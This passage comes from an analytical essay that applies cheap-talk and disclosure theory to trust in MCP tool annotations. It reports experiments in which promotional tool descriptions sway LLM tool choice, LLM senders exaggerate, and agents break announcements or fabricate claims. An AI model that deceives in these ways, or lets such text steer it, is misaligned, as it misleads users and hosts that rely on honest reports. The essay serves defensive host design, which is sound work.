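These are the best outcomes, and nothing guarantees them. If hosts ignore annotations, operators have no reason to set them with care, and hosts are then right to ignore them. Dean points out that theory can never rule out this "babbling" outcome. Sobel and Crawford show that both sides would prefer the finest set of ranges if they could agree on it before the operator learned its type. This supports publishing a convention on what each hint means, even if nobody can enforce it.

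### Why "safe" is the vaguest message

The top range is always the widest. At b = 0.05 it covers more than half of all tools, while the bottom range covers about one in eight. Every operator wants its tool rated somewhat higher than it merits, so an operator at a cut-off would choose the higher message unless that message overshot the rating it wants. The range above the cut-off has to be wide enough to cause that overshoot. A host should therefore take a claim that a tool is safe to mean only that the tool isn't among the worst.

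That can be enough. Suppose, as in the running example, that a tenth of all tools are harmful, and put them at the bottom of the scale, from 0 to 0.1. With two messages, the cut-off is at ½ − 2b. For any bias up to 0.2, the cut-off is 0.1 or higher, so no harmful tool makes a safe claim and r is zero apart from honest mistakes. Between 0.2 and 0.25, r is 20b − 4, which passes the 0.045 limit at b = 0.202 and reaches 1 at b = 0.25. The mapping is loose, because the host in the running example can only prompt or skip, and the exact figures depend on the even spread of types. But because r rises so steeply, a host does not need a precise estimate of b, only a fair idea of whether the operator's bias is below or above this range.

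### When every operator wants fewer prompts

The model assumes that the operator of the most dangerous tool wants prompts. That is plausible for a developer who will get the complaints when something goes wrong, but not for an operator who wants uninterrupted calls whatever the tool does. For operators of the second kind, the result is much more negative.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) models agents that advertise their skills to one another. Each provider is either reliable or unreliable and knows which. Callers reward a provider according to how reliable they believe it is, and Mittal calls this reward the "trust price". Advertisements are free and nobody verifies them. Theorem 1 proves that, under these conditions, no equilibrium separates the two kinds of provider. Applied to tools, the proof runs as follows.

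1. Suppose two annotations are in use and leave the host with different beliefs. After `readOnlyHint: true` it puts the chance of harm at 3%, and after `readOnlyHint: false` at 40%.
2. Some operator is setting the flag to false.
3. That operator could set it to true for free. The host sees only the flag, so it would put that tool at 3% as well and treat it better.
4. The operator would therefore switch, which means that the starting point was not an equilibrium.

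So every annotation in use must leave the host with the same belief, and by Bayes' rule that belief is the one it started with. In the running example the chance of harm stays at 10% after any claim, r is 1, and the host should prompt. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) reaches the same result in a model of mutual reassurance between hostile groups. It also shows how delicate the result is, since some information returns as soon as a message costs the untrustworthy side even slightly more than the trustworthy one. (Mittal's second theorem concerns costs of that kind, which belong with penalties.)

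Mittal also considers developers who can pay to make an unreliable agent reliable. If callers can't see the difference, paying earns the developer nothing, so nobody does it and the market ends up unreliable. For tools, this would mean q rises over time. The argument assumes that callers' beliefs are the only reward for good work. Many developers use their own tools or answer to an employer who does, so a complete collapse seems unlikely, but there is still pressure toward unreliability.

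### Do operators always want the better rating?

The proof works only if every operator, including those of harmful tools, strictly prefers the better rating. This is a natural assumption for agent cards, because an agent gets the task only if the orchestrator picks it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ranking manipulation among the things a correctly signed card may contain.

For tool annotations, it is less obvious whether the server's interests allow a bare claim to inform. In the running example, a prompt takes ten seconds, which is worth 10 cents at 36 dollars an hour. That makes H, the average loss from an unapproved call to a harmful tool, 20 dollars. Suppose the operator earns one cent more when a call goes through without a prompt. If the harm is accidental, the operator of a harmful tool still prefers the prompt as long as an unapproved call costs the operator more than one cent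 on average, which is one two-thousandth of what it costs the user. An operator who loses a customer worth 50 dollars after one such call in a thousand loses an average of five cents per call, so it has a selfish reason to label the tool correctly.

An established service with paying customers may therefore pass the test even if it cares little about its users. An anonymous author of a free tool, whose users never find out which tool deleted their files, loses nothing and keeps the cent. A thief gains from the harm itself, and no plausible loss of customers would offset that gain.

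The word "strictly" also matters, because an operator whose label changes nothing has no reason to lie about it. In the running example, the host prompts whether the chance of harm is 10% or 3%, so the label doesn't affect what it does. Annotations can therefore be informative as long as hosts don't act on them. That may be roughly the present situation, since most open-source hosts ignore the labels used to estimate r at 0.31. The theorem implies that r would move towards 1 once hosts acted on the labels, but it doesn't give a rate, and many developers might never bother to lie.

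### How far honest authors help

Some developers will label a destructive tool as destructive whatever it costs them, and Mittal's proof leaves them out. Suppose a share h of developers are like this, while the rest call every tool safe. If all harmless tools carry a safe claim, a harmful tool carries one only when its developer belongs to the second group, so

r = 1 − h

In the running example of 1,000 tools, if h = 50%, then 50 harmful tools and 900 harmless ones make the claim, so the chance that a tool making the claim is harmful falls from 10% to 5.3%. At h = 90%, it falls to 1.1%. h must be at least 95.5% for it to fall below the 0.5% threshold.

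The h in this formula is the share of honest developers among those who make harmful tools. It is probably lower than the share among all developers, because people who write a tool to steal data do not label it truthfully. A survey showing that most developers are honest would therefore not settle whether the host should prompt. If 10 of the 100 harmful tools are malicious and every other developer is perfectly honest and careful, r is 0.1 and the host should still prompt.

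Dishonest operators also choose what to imitate. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) studies a population in which some senders always tell the truth and some receivers believe whatever they hear. The other senders exaggerate and their messages cluster, which makes experienced receivers sceptical. A receiver who understands this may respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action. Something similar may hold for tools. If dishonest operators tend to set every hint on every tool to its most reassuring value, that pattern could deserve less trust than a mixed set of labels. Hosts that trust any server the user has installed are like the naive receivers, and their trust gives operators a reason to exaggerate.

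*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Olszewski with a more encouraging result. The sender might be an honest type, and a strategic sender wants to be taken for one. If the strategic sender wants this strongly enough, the only equilibrium is full honesty. This could apply to a firm that sells many tools and would lose trust in all of them over one false label, but it hardly applies to an account opened last week.

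### Firms on both sides, and admissions

If the same firm runs the server and the host, b is close to zero and the limit on the number of ranges disappears. Dean gives the example of a bomb disposal squad, whose members have every reason to tell each other the truth. A company's assistant can likewise believe the flags on the company's own ticketing server, apart from honest mistakes. Who sets the flags still matters, because a team with a target for how often people use its server has a small bias of its own.

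A host that doesn't share an owner with the server can get part of the same benefit by not using the publisher's words. In *Cartograph* (2026), a system for finding tools across many servers, the organisation that deploys the tools has its own language model write the descriptions that the agent searches, and then signs them. This removes the publisher's bias only to the extent that the model has information beyond the publisher's account. If the model just rewords the original description, it will repeat any false claims.

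Admissions are a simpler case, because a host can believe them even from a server it knows nothing about. An operator who marks a tool as destructive is asking for more prompts, and nobody who wants fewer would do that to a harmless tool. Honest developers and those who fear accidents do make such admissions. `destructiveHint: true` from a stranger is therefore good evidence, and MCP's rule that hosts should ignore annotations from untrusted servers is stricter than it needs to be. Blume and colleagues report a similar result by Morgan and Stocken, who study a receiver unsure whether the sender is biased. Unbiased senders can reveal low states perfectly because biased ones don't want to imitate them. An admission is weaker evidence, however, if the developer has other reasons to make it. A cautious developer may mark everything as destructive so that any accident becomes the user's fault,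 and a clever one may admit a minor risk to make a false claim elsewhere seem honest.

### Comparing a server's own tools

Most servers offer several tools, so they can make comparisons between tools, which Mittal's theorem does not cover. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, prove that a sender who knows about two or more separate things can always make some believable comparison between them. This holds however biased the sender is, if the receiver knows what the sender wants and what the sender wants does not depend on the facts.

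Suppose a server has two tools, A and B, and the host considers every safety level from 0 to 1 equally likely for each, so it initially rates both at ½. The operator wants the two tools to have as much total freedom as possible and doesn't favour either one. If the operator says that A is safer than B, the host raises its estimate for A to ⅔ and lowers its estimate for B to ⅓. If the operator says that B is safer, the estimates are reversed. Their total is 1 in both cases, so the operator gains nothing by misreporting the order and may as well report the true one. The host gains because it can focus its prompts on the riskier tool.

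Informing the host is harder if the operator cares more about one tool. Suppose users call A four times as often, so freedom for A is worth four times as much to the operator. The operator would then name A every time, and the host would learn nothing. Chakraborty and Harbaugh solve this by tilting the comparison. In this example, their construction has the operator recommend B whenever B's safety is more than 0.32 plus 0.36 times A's, and recommend A otherwise.

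| Recommendation | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Value to the operator (4 × A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| A | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

Praise for B affects the host much more than praise for the favourite, which the host already expects. The operator again has nothing to gain from lying.

An operator may even have a reason to volunteer such comparisons. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's applications, a seller who reveals which of two products is better raises the chance of a sale from ½ to ⅔, because the buyer is now fairly confident about one of them. Something similar could work in the running example. Suppose a server has three tools, each with an independent 10% chance of being harmful. The host prompts for all three, but offers to exempt one and lets the operator choose which. If the operator names the safest, the exempted tool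 is harmful only when all three are. The chance of that is 0.1%, which is below the 0.5% threshold. With two tools it would be 1%, which is too high.

Under this scheme, a malicious operator would name the harmful tool for exemption, because that is the one he wants to run unseen. His preferences depend on the facts, which violates the theorem's second condition. Harm is also unlikely to be independent across a server's tools. If every tool is harmful on one server in a hundred, the exempted tool is harmful at least 1% of the time, however the tools are ranked.

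Even a harmless operator may mislead the host, because if it gains nothing from either lying or telling the truth, a trivial preference can decide what it says. If the operator slightly favours A for a reason the host doesn't know, it will recommend A regardless of the facts. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give conditions under which their comparisons survive some doubt about the sender's preferences, for instance when the receiver is nearly certain of exactly what the sender wants. But Diehl and Kuzmics showed in 2021 that none of them survives if the receiver has even slight doubts of a more general kind, a result that *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) takes as its starting point.

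A slight preference for honesty can reverse the choice. Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, studies a sender who cares mainly about its own payoff but uses ethics to break ties. With two possible states of the world, either sympathy for the receiver or dislike of lying can make communication stable. With more states, these motives sometimes fail, and sympathy can even disrupt communication. In Barton's example, a salesperson can make a sale only if the customer risks an expensive mistake. A kind salesperson is unwilling to cause that mistake, so communication breaks down.

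I expect comparisons to work best where the operator's stakes are low and similar across tools, as in an ordinary office product. The host can help by setting a fixed number of exemptions. An operator asked to pick one tool to exempt can't call all of them safe, as it could if asked to label each one.

### Why a little noise can help

Blume and colleagues show that a few transmission errors can make senders more truthful, even though errors usually destroy information. They start from the Crawford-Sobel model and replace a small share of messages at random with other messages, without the receiver knowing which ones. At b = 0.1 without errors, the best outcome has two ranges with a cut-off at 0.3. If one message in 126 is replaced, three ranges become possible, with cut-offs at 0.04 and 0.32.

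This works by making stray messages look like admissions. Operators of the most dangerous tools, from 0 to 0.04, spread themselves over almost all the available messages, so nearly every erroneous message is one that they also use. A host that receives one of these messages knows there is a one in six chance that it is an error, so it grants a freedom of 0.10 instead of the 0.02 it would grant if it were sure the message was an admission. That is closer to what those operators wanted, so they have less reason to exaggerate.

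The host's average loss falls only from 37/1200 to 36/1200, because the errors and the milder treatment of dangerous tools offset most of the benefit from the finer ranges. Noise matters more when the bias is between 0.25 and 0.5, because some communication is then possible only with noise. Noise has no effect when every operator wants the top rating regardless of the tool, since they would all still send whichever message earned it.

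Nobody is likely to scramble annotations on purpose for a 3% improvement. The mechanism also suggests a more practical lesson, that harsh treatment of admissions discourages them. Blume and colleagues cite a result by Goltsman and others that a receiver does better still if it can commit in advance to a response to each message. Host software can do that because its developers publish the rules before any server sends a label. They might promise a short, neutral prompt for tools that servers label destructive, and keep the alarming prompt for unlabeled tools.

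### Questions for judging a particular operator

Nobody can determine b from a server's tool list, but a host's developer or an administrator can often tell which side of the threshold an operator is on by asking about the operator's circumstances.

- If this tool were harmful, would its operator still want the host to skip the prompt? If so, Mittal's theorem applies and only the operator's honesty stands behind the claim.
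- Could the operator profit from the damage? A tool that handles mail, payments or customer files gives a dishonest operator something to take. A unit converter with no access to anything does not.
- What does one more uninterrupted call earn? A fee per call or a registry that ranks servers by use creates a steady bias. A flat subscription creates much less.
- How much of the user's loss comes back to the operator? This depends on whether users can trace an accident to the tool, and on whether the operator has customers to lose.
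- Has the operator labelled any of its own tools as destructive? Admissions show that somebody looked at the tools one by one and accepted some extra prompts.
- How many hosts skip prompts because of this flag? The more that do, the more a false one is worth.

Two servers might each offer a tool marked read-only. One belongs to a payroll company that charges a yearly fee and marks 12 of its 40 tools as destructive. If a lookup changed somebody's salary, customers would complain within the hour. The company's bias is probably small, and the main worry is a careless label. The other server is a free document converter from an anonymous author with no other products. The files it handles are worth money, and a user whose contract leaked would have no reason to suspect it, so the host should treat the converter's read-only flag as if r were 1.

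## How language models write and read such claims

Cheap-talk theory assumes that the receiver knows the sender is biased and discounts the message accordingly. When an agent considers a tool, a language model usually reads the description, and one may also have written it. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) summarises experiments in which human senders revealed more than theory predicts, and human receivers put too much trust in senders they knew to be biased. Experiments with language models show some of the same tendencies, as well as others that are harder for a host to correct.

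### Praise changes which tool a model picks

In 2025, Faghih and colleagues edited the descriptions of tools without changing what the tools did. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) reports that a combination of assertive wording, claims of active maintenance and usage examples led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use the edited tool more than ten times as often. Wang reused one of these edits, the claim that the tool is "the most effective function for this purpose and should be called whenever possible". It added 49 percentage points to the share of trials in which GPT-5.4-nano picked the tool, and 38 points for GPT-5.4-mini.

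That sentence is close to an order, so Wang also tested ordinary advertising. In each trial, one of the same two models received a request and had to call one of two tools. In the main comparison, the tools had the same function, but one description included up to four kinds of praise: superlatives ("a world-class weather forecast tool"), popularity, endorsements from unnamed experts, and promises of delighted users. Wang ran every trial in both tool orders and fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. With all four kinds of praise, nano picked the tool 96% of the time, up from 53% without praise, and mini picked it 90% of the time, up from 47%. The effect was somewhat smaller, at 35 and 31 percentage points, on three kinds of task that Wang had held back for a final test.

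Such praise swayed the two models about as much as a checkable specification did. A single superlative raised picks by 31 points for nano and 39 for mini, and a checkable specification raised them by 28 and 40. A reader who followed the theory would ignore the praise, because any provider can write it, and give more weight to a statement that somebody could check, such as the resolution of a weather forecast. In an earlier exploratory test with four models, adding invented statistics and endorsements to empty praise made no measurable difference.

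Neither model ever picked a praised tool that covered only the United States when the user asked about Nairobi. But when the praised tool had a numerical limit too small for the job, such as three recipients for a newsletter with 120 subscribers, praise raised how often nano picked it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%.

Wang's test closest to a safety decision concerned data access. One weather tool's description disclosed that the tool needed continuous access to the user's location and contacts and shared location data with partners. Its rival needed only a city name. Across tasks of this kind, praise raised nano's picks of the intrusive tool by 3 points, and mini never picked it. Both models therefore gave weight to an unfavourable admission, as the theory recommends. But the user's request stated that the task needed no personal data, which made the choice easy, and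 an operator who wants the data can leave the admission out. None of these trials tested a false claim of safety, so they show how readily text changes a model's choice but not how much a lie about safety would change it.

### What happens when every provider praises

Wang uses a prisoner's dilemma to explain why providers would write such text. Suppose praise multiplies a tool's odds of being picked by 23, as it does for nano. If two providers offer equivalent tools and only one praises its own, that provider gets 23 of every 24 calls. If both do, each gets half the calls, as before, but has paid for the writing. If one then stopped alone, its share would fall from 50% to 4%. Praise therefore remains worthwhile until it costs 92% of the provider's equal share of the traffic for nano, and 82% for mini.

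If every provider praises its tools, the model is no more likely to pick a harmful tool than before. The host is worse off when only some providers do. Suppose ten tools can do a job and, as in the running example, one of them is harmful. If only the harmful tool's provider praises it, and the factor of 23 still applies with ten tools, the model picks that tool 23 times out of 32. The chance that the host is looking at a call to a harmful tool therefore rises from 10% to 72%, and the largest acceptable r falls from 0.045 to about 0.002.

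Wang measured the factor only with two tools, so 72% is an illustration, though not a far-fetched one. In an exploratory test with five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini picked the tool with sales text every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it in 47% of trials, against 20% by chance. A host that estimates q from the tools the user has installed may therefore underestimate it, because the relevant q is the one for the tools the model calls.

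### Why a "Sponsored" label is a poor correction

Disclosing the sender's interest should help, since the reader needs to know the bias to discount it. Wang (2026) concluded in *Agent-Facing Information Design in LLM Tool Registries*, an earlier version of the same study, that disclosure "fails structurally", but the revised version reports a more mixed result. The table gives the share of trials in which each model picked the listing with sales text, calculated from Wang's figures for three kinds of consumer request.

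| Model | No disclosure | "Sponsored" label on the listing | General warning in the model's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 65% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | 58% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 34% | 51% |

Both listings described the same tool, so a model that discounted the sales text correctly would pick each of them half the time. The label lowered the sponsored listing's share by 26 to 34 points in four models, but three of those still favoured it. Claude overcorrected and picked it only a third of the time. This is understandable, because the label shows that somebody has a commercial interest but not how much the wording has influenced the model. The warning that some tools came from commercial partners changed only Claude's choices, and it then picked the sponsored listing close to 50% of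 the time.

These tests were exploratory, and Wang had chosen kinds of request on which sales text worked especially well. With so few of them, some of the label's apparent effects could be chance. Even so, a host's developer shouldn't assume that adding a sentence about bias to the model's instructions will make the model discount sales text by the right amount, or at all.

### Models as senders in the Crawford-Sobel model

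*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as senders. Each prompt gave the model a number between 0 and 1, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B each did this for 200 numbers, at five levels of bias and with three sets of instructions, producing 12,000 messages in total. One set of instructions was neutral, one told the model to maximise its payoff, and one stressed honesty.

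The table compares these messages with the coarse ranges the theory predicts. Informativeness runs from 0, when the messages reveal nothing, to 1, when they always place the number in the correct one of 20 equal bins. The predictions are for the most informative outcome the theory allows.

| Bias (b) | Ranges predicted | Informativeness, predicted | Informativeness, measured | Receiver's average loss, predicted | Receiver's average loss, measured |
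|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.0132 | 0.0010 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.0263 | 0.0035 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.0352 | 0.0103 |

The messages were 1.8 to 4.2 times as informative as predicted. The models reported roughly the true number plus their bias, rather than a range, and instructing them to maximise their payoff made little difference.

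A receiver can undo exaggeration of this kind. For a tool with a safety of 0.40 and a sender with a bias of 0.08, the line fitted to the messages gives a report of about 0.46. A host that knows the line can subtract 0.077 and divide by 0.968 to recover 0.40. In the best outcome under the theory, the same tool would fall in the top range, from 0.35 to 1, and the host would estimate its safety as 0.67.

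The correction works only if the receiver reads the number as a number. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tried a receiver that compared the messages by similarity of meaning, a common text-processing technique. With that receiver, the average informativeness of the same messages fell from 0.86 to 0.30, about what the theory predicts for a strategic sender. It fell because the receiver couldn't extract the information, almost all of which was still in the messages.

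It is less clear how much this should reassure a host. Llama passed only 1 of 15 checks of whether it understood the game, so it may have just repeated the number it saw, although excluding Llama changes the results little. A bigger problem is that the receiver worked out its correction afterwards, so no sender had a chance to respond by exaggerating more. A host also rarely knows b, and if a model writes an honest description that might reduce calls to the operator's tools, the operator can edit it before publishing.

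### Different models treat announcements differently

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that both make announcements and respond to them in *When Agents Lie*. (This is a different team from the one that compared tool descriptions with code.) In each round, five agents privately wrote a plan, took turns announcing an action, and then privately chose an action. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six games of ten rounds each, in single-model and mixed groups.

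No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. In groups made up only of Claude agents, Claude never broke an announcement in a game where the reward depends on the least effort anyone makes, but it broke 61.9% of them in a game where one player has to volunteer to give up some reward or everybody loses. GPT's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across the six games, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agent's private plan had already named the other action in more than 90% of cases. A good record in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how a model will describe a tool when its instructions reward a false description.

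The mixed groups put agents that read announcements differently in the same game. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but if all five do so they score 2 points each, compared with 3 if they all order the cheap one. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82 points per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. When the others announced the cheap meal, Llama tended to order it, and they ordered the expensive one. Speaking last, after hearing all four announcements, lowered Llama's average further, to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents.

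Shi and colleagues describe Llama as acting as if announcements were binding and the other two models as if they were cheap talk, but Llama's behavior may not fit that description. Each expensive order lowers everyone's score by 1.2 points, so an agent that orders the cheap meal while the other four order the expensive one scores −1.8. If the others always ordered the expensive meal, Llama's averages imply that it chose the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. In all-Llama groups, agents announced the expensive meal and then nearly always ordered the cheap one, so they don't seem to have treated announcements as binding.

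A safer conclusion is that models can respond very differently to the same words and may keep responding the same way after ten rounds of losses, though the losses were much smaller in most of the other games. So if a host relies on a model's reading of a description to decide whether to prompt the user, switching models can change the host's security policy even if no one changes a setting.

### What partial checking does to senders and readers

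An agent can spend resources to check some claims about a tool but cannot check others. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk for this situation. The sender knows 12 facts in the small game, or 24 in the large one, about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. Each fact has a value from 0 to 4. The sender chooses which facts to state and what values to give, and adds a short persuasive text. Half of the facts are checkable, but the reader can make only two to four checks in the small game and three to eight in the large one. The reader then estimates the value of every fact, including those the sender left out.

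The payoffs work as follows:

- The reader scores for accuracy and pays for each check.
- On some facts, the sender scores when the reader's estimate is correct. On others, it scores more the higher the estimate, whatever the truth.
- The sender pays for each claim it makes.
- If a fully reliable check contradicts any claim, the sender loses its entire score for persuasion in that episode and still pays for its claims.

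For facts where a higher estimate is always better for the sender, the sender is in the same position as the provider in Mittal's theorem. It has no reason to lie about the other facts.

Five models played both roles against one another in 30 versions of the game, and each pairing played 90 episodes at each size. The table shows the models' average scores over both sizes and their behavior as senders in the small game. Mahmud and colleagues weight the last three columns by how much each fact matters to the sender, and 0 means the model never showed that behavior.

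| Model | Score as sender | Score as reader | Facts omitted | False claims about checkable facts | False claims about uncheckable facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.46 | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

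The choice of reader mattered much more than the choice of sender. The senders' averages differ by at most 0.07, and the readers' by 0.65. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which estimated the facts about as accurately as the other readers in the small game but spent more than twice as much on checks as any of them.

Kimi did well in the small game by fabricating and exaggerating freely. In the large game, other models caught it more often, and Grok overtook it. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a reader are "largely inverse". Kimi and Gemini fit that pattern, but Grok did reasonably well in both roles and GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both, so these five models are weak evidence for a general rule.

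To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers reran one pairing, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the reader, under two other sets of rules. When Grok could claim anything without penalty and the reader could check nothing, Grok fabricated and exaggerated far more than under the original rules. When the reader automatically saw the truth about any fact Grok chose to state, Grok largely stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable facts instead. The reader's estimates were most accurate with these automatic checks and least accurate with no checks.

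MCP annotations today resemble the version without checks. If an operator wants the best rating and has a model write its descriptions, a host should expect fabrication now and omissions once someone starts checking. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found orderly exaggeration instead, probably because the incentives were different. Their senders' goal was an estimate slightly above the truth, while MixTalk's senders aim for the highest possible estimate of some facts and are instructed to be persuasive.

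Readers improved when they checked more selectively. Mahmud and colleagues used their logs to find the best reader in each episode, and recorded which claims these readers checked and how much they spent. They put these figures into Grok's instructions, along with a spending limit 25% above the best readers' average. Wang's warning had not given the model quantities to follow. Grok's score as a reader rose by 0.8% in the small game and 6.5% in the large one. In the large game, its spending on checks fell by almost a fifth with no loss of accuracy.

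### Putting the discount in code

To decide whether to prompt the user, a host can use its own code, which reads the tool's annotations, or a model, which reads the tool's description. Only the code can apply a discount set in advance. In the running example, the host's developer might enter r = 0.31 for a read-only flag from an unfamiliar server. The code then prompts the user regardless of the description's wording or the user's choice of model. An administrator who thinks 0.31 is wrong can find and change it.

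A model that reads the text also discounts it somewhat, but nobody chose that discount, and it varies with things unrelated to safety. When Wang gave nano and mini two identical listings, the first one's share of picks was about 72 percentage points higher. In the running example, a claim of safety has to cut the odds of harm by a factor of about 22 to justify skipping a prompt. Uninformative praise raised nano's odds of picking a tool by a factor of 23. These figures measure different things, and a choice between equivalent tools is easier to sway than a judgement about danger. But they suggest that wording alone could influence a model as much as the evidence the host is looking for. Qwen Code has a model classify each call, so it is open to this influence if that model sees the server's text.

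Models stronger than any in these experiments are now in use and may be better at ignoring sales talk. A developer can test this by adding praise to some descriptions, removing it from others and counting how many decisions change. The test needs repeating whenever the host changes models.

Code can also limit what the model reads when it chooses a tool. In Wang's tests with numerical limits, nano picked the adequate tool in 49% of trials when the limits were in prose and the inadequate tool carried praise. Moving the limits into separate fields raised this to 75%, and deleting the praise as well raised it to 88%. For mini, separate fields alone made no difference, but it picked the adequate tool every time once the praise was deleted. *BiasBusters* proposes a stricter rule, which is to keep only the relevant tools and pick among them at random. In the example with ten tools, that would bring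 the chance of calling the harmful one back from 72% to 10%.

Operators can learn which flag earns an exemption from fixed code, so the r in the code may go out of date. Code that looks only at flags will also miss a sentence in the description that contradicts them. A model can help if the host lets its reading of the text add prompts but never remove them. If the model finds a sign that a "read-only" tool sends email, the host prompts. If it finds only reassurance, the code's decision stands, so an operator can't persuade the model to skip a prompt. A false alarm adds only one unnecessary prompt.

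## What a missing annotation tells the host

Many tools make no claim to be safe, so the host has nothing to apply its preset discount to. Under MCP's pessimistic defaults, it has to assume the worst about these tools. Disclosure theory can justify this assumption, but only under conditions that tool annotations mostly fail to meet.

### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose tools come in five equally likely safety grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each operator knows its tool's grade and can either prove it to the host for free or stay silent. No operator can prove a false grade. Every operator wants the host to rate its tool as highly as possible, and the host rates a silent tool at the average grade of the tools it expects to be silent. An operator therefore discloses if its tool's grade is above that average.

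| Round | Grades still silent | Host's estimate for a silent tool | Grades that then disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | none |

Once the operators of the best tools disclose, the average grade of the silent tools falls, which gives the operators of the best remaining tools a reason to disclose too. In the end only grade 1 tools are silent, and the host is right to assume the worst about a silent tool. Economists call this *unraveling*. The rounds are steps in an argument and need not take any time, since an operator who can follow the argument will disclose at once.

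Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples each and who cannot lie about how many a box contains. If a label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. They should assume that a box with no label is empty. The seller is a monopolist with no long-term relationship with the buyers, so the result requires neither competition nor reputation.

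The same logic applies to partial claims. Suppose hosts could rely on annotations, and a server declared a tool non-destructive without declaring it read-only. The host should conclude that the tool changes something, since the operator of a read-only tool would have made the stronger claim.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one disclosed. Tool descriptions are often limited in a similar way. If a description has room for three reassuring facts, a reader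 should assume that the operator left out less reassuring ones.

Unraveling needs five conditions:

- No operator can make a false claim.
- Every operator has evidence of its tool's grade, and the host knows this.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Every operator wants the better rating.
- The host is sceptical of silence, and operators expect it to be.

Wu (2022) proves a general version in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if senders can prove any true statement and always want a higher rating, and if the receiver gains less and less from each further increase in its action.

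Milgrom points out that the buyer in the basic model must also be able to detect when the salesman is holding something back. A host can detect this for the four MCP hints, because it can see that a field is empty, but not for facts that have no field. For example, none of the hints covers access to sensitive data, so the host can't tell whether a server that doesn't mention such access is withholding something.

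### When some operators have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price if released but would not change the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a bad forecast or has no forecast.

To put numbers on this, let a tool's safety be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and suppose only half of all operators have evidence of it. The host can't tell which half an operator belongs to. Operators with evidence disclose if their tool's safety is above some cut-off t. The silent group then has two parts:

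- Operators without evidence are half of the total, and their tools have an average safety of ½.
- Operators who have evidence but whose tools are below t are a share t/2 of the total, and their tools have an average safety of t/2.

The host's estimate for a silent tool is the weighted average of the two:

estimate = (½ × ½ + t/2 × t/2) / (½ + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t)

An operator exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by disclosing, which earns a rating of t, and by staying silent. Setting the estimate equal to t gives

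t² + 2t − 1 = 0

so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Operators with evidence stay silent if their tools are below 0.414, and the host rates every silent tool at 0.414.

About 71% of tools in this example have no annotation, but only 21% lack one because their operators chose to leave it out. About 41% of the tools without annotations are safer than the cut-off, so a host that assumed the worst about all of them would be badly wrong. Even a small share of operators without evidence lets others hide unfavourable evidence. The cut-off is 0.24 if 90% of operators have evidence and 0.09 if 99% do.

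Operators who don't care about their rating have the same effect. If half of all operators never disclose because they wrote the tool for themselves and published it as an afterthought, the equation and the cut-off are the same as before.

### When disclosure costs something

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure also stops the unraveling. Zhu explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015), a set of slides on that model, that this happens because investors who see no disclosure can't tell whether the news is bad or is good but not good enough to justify the cost.

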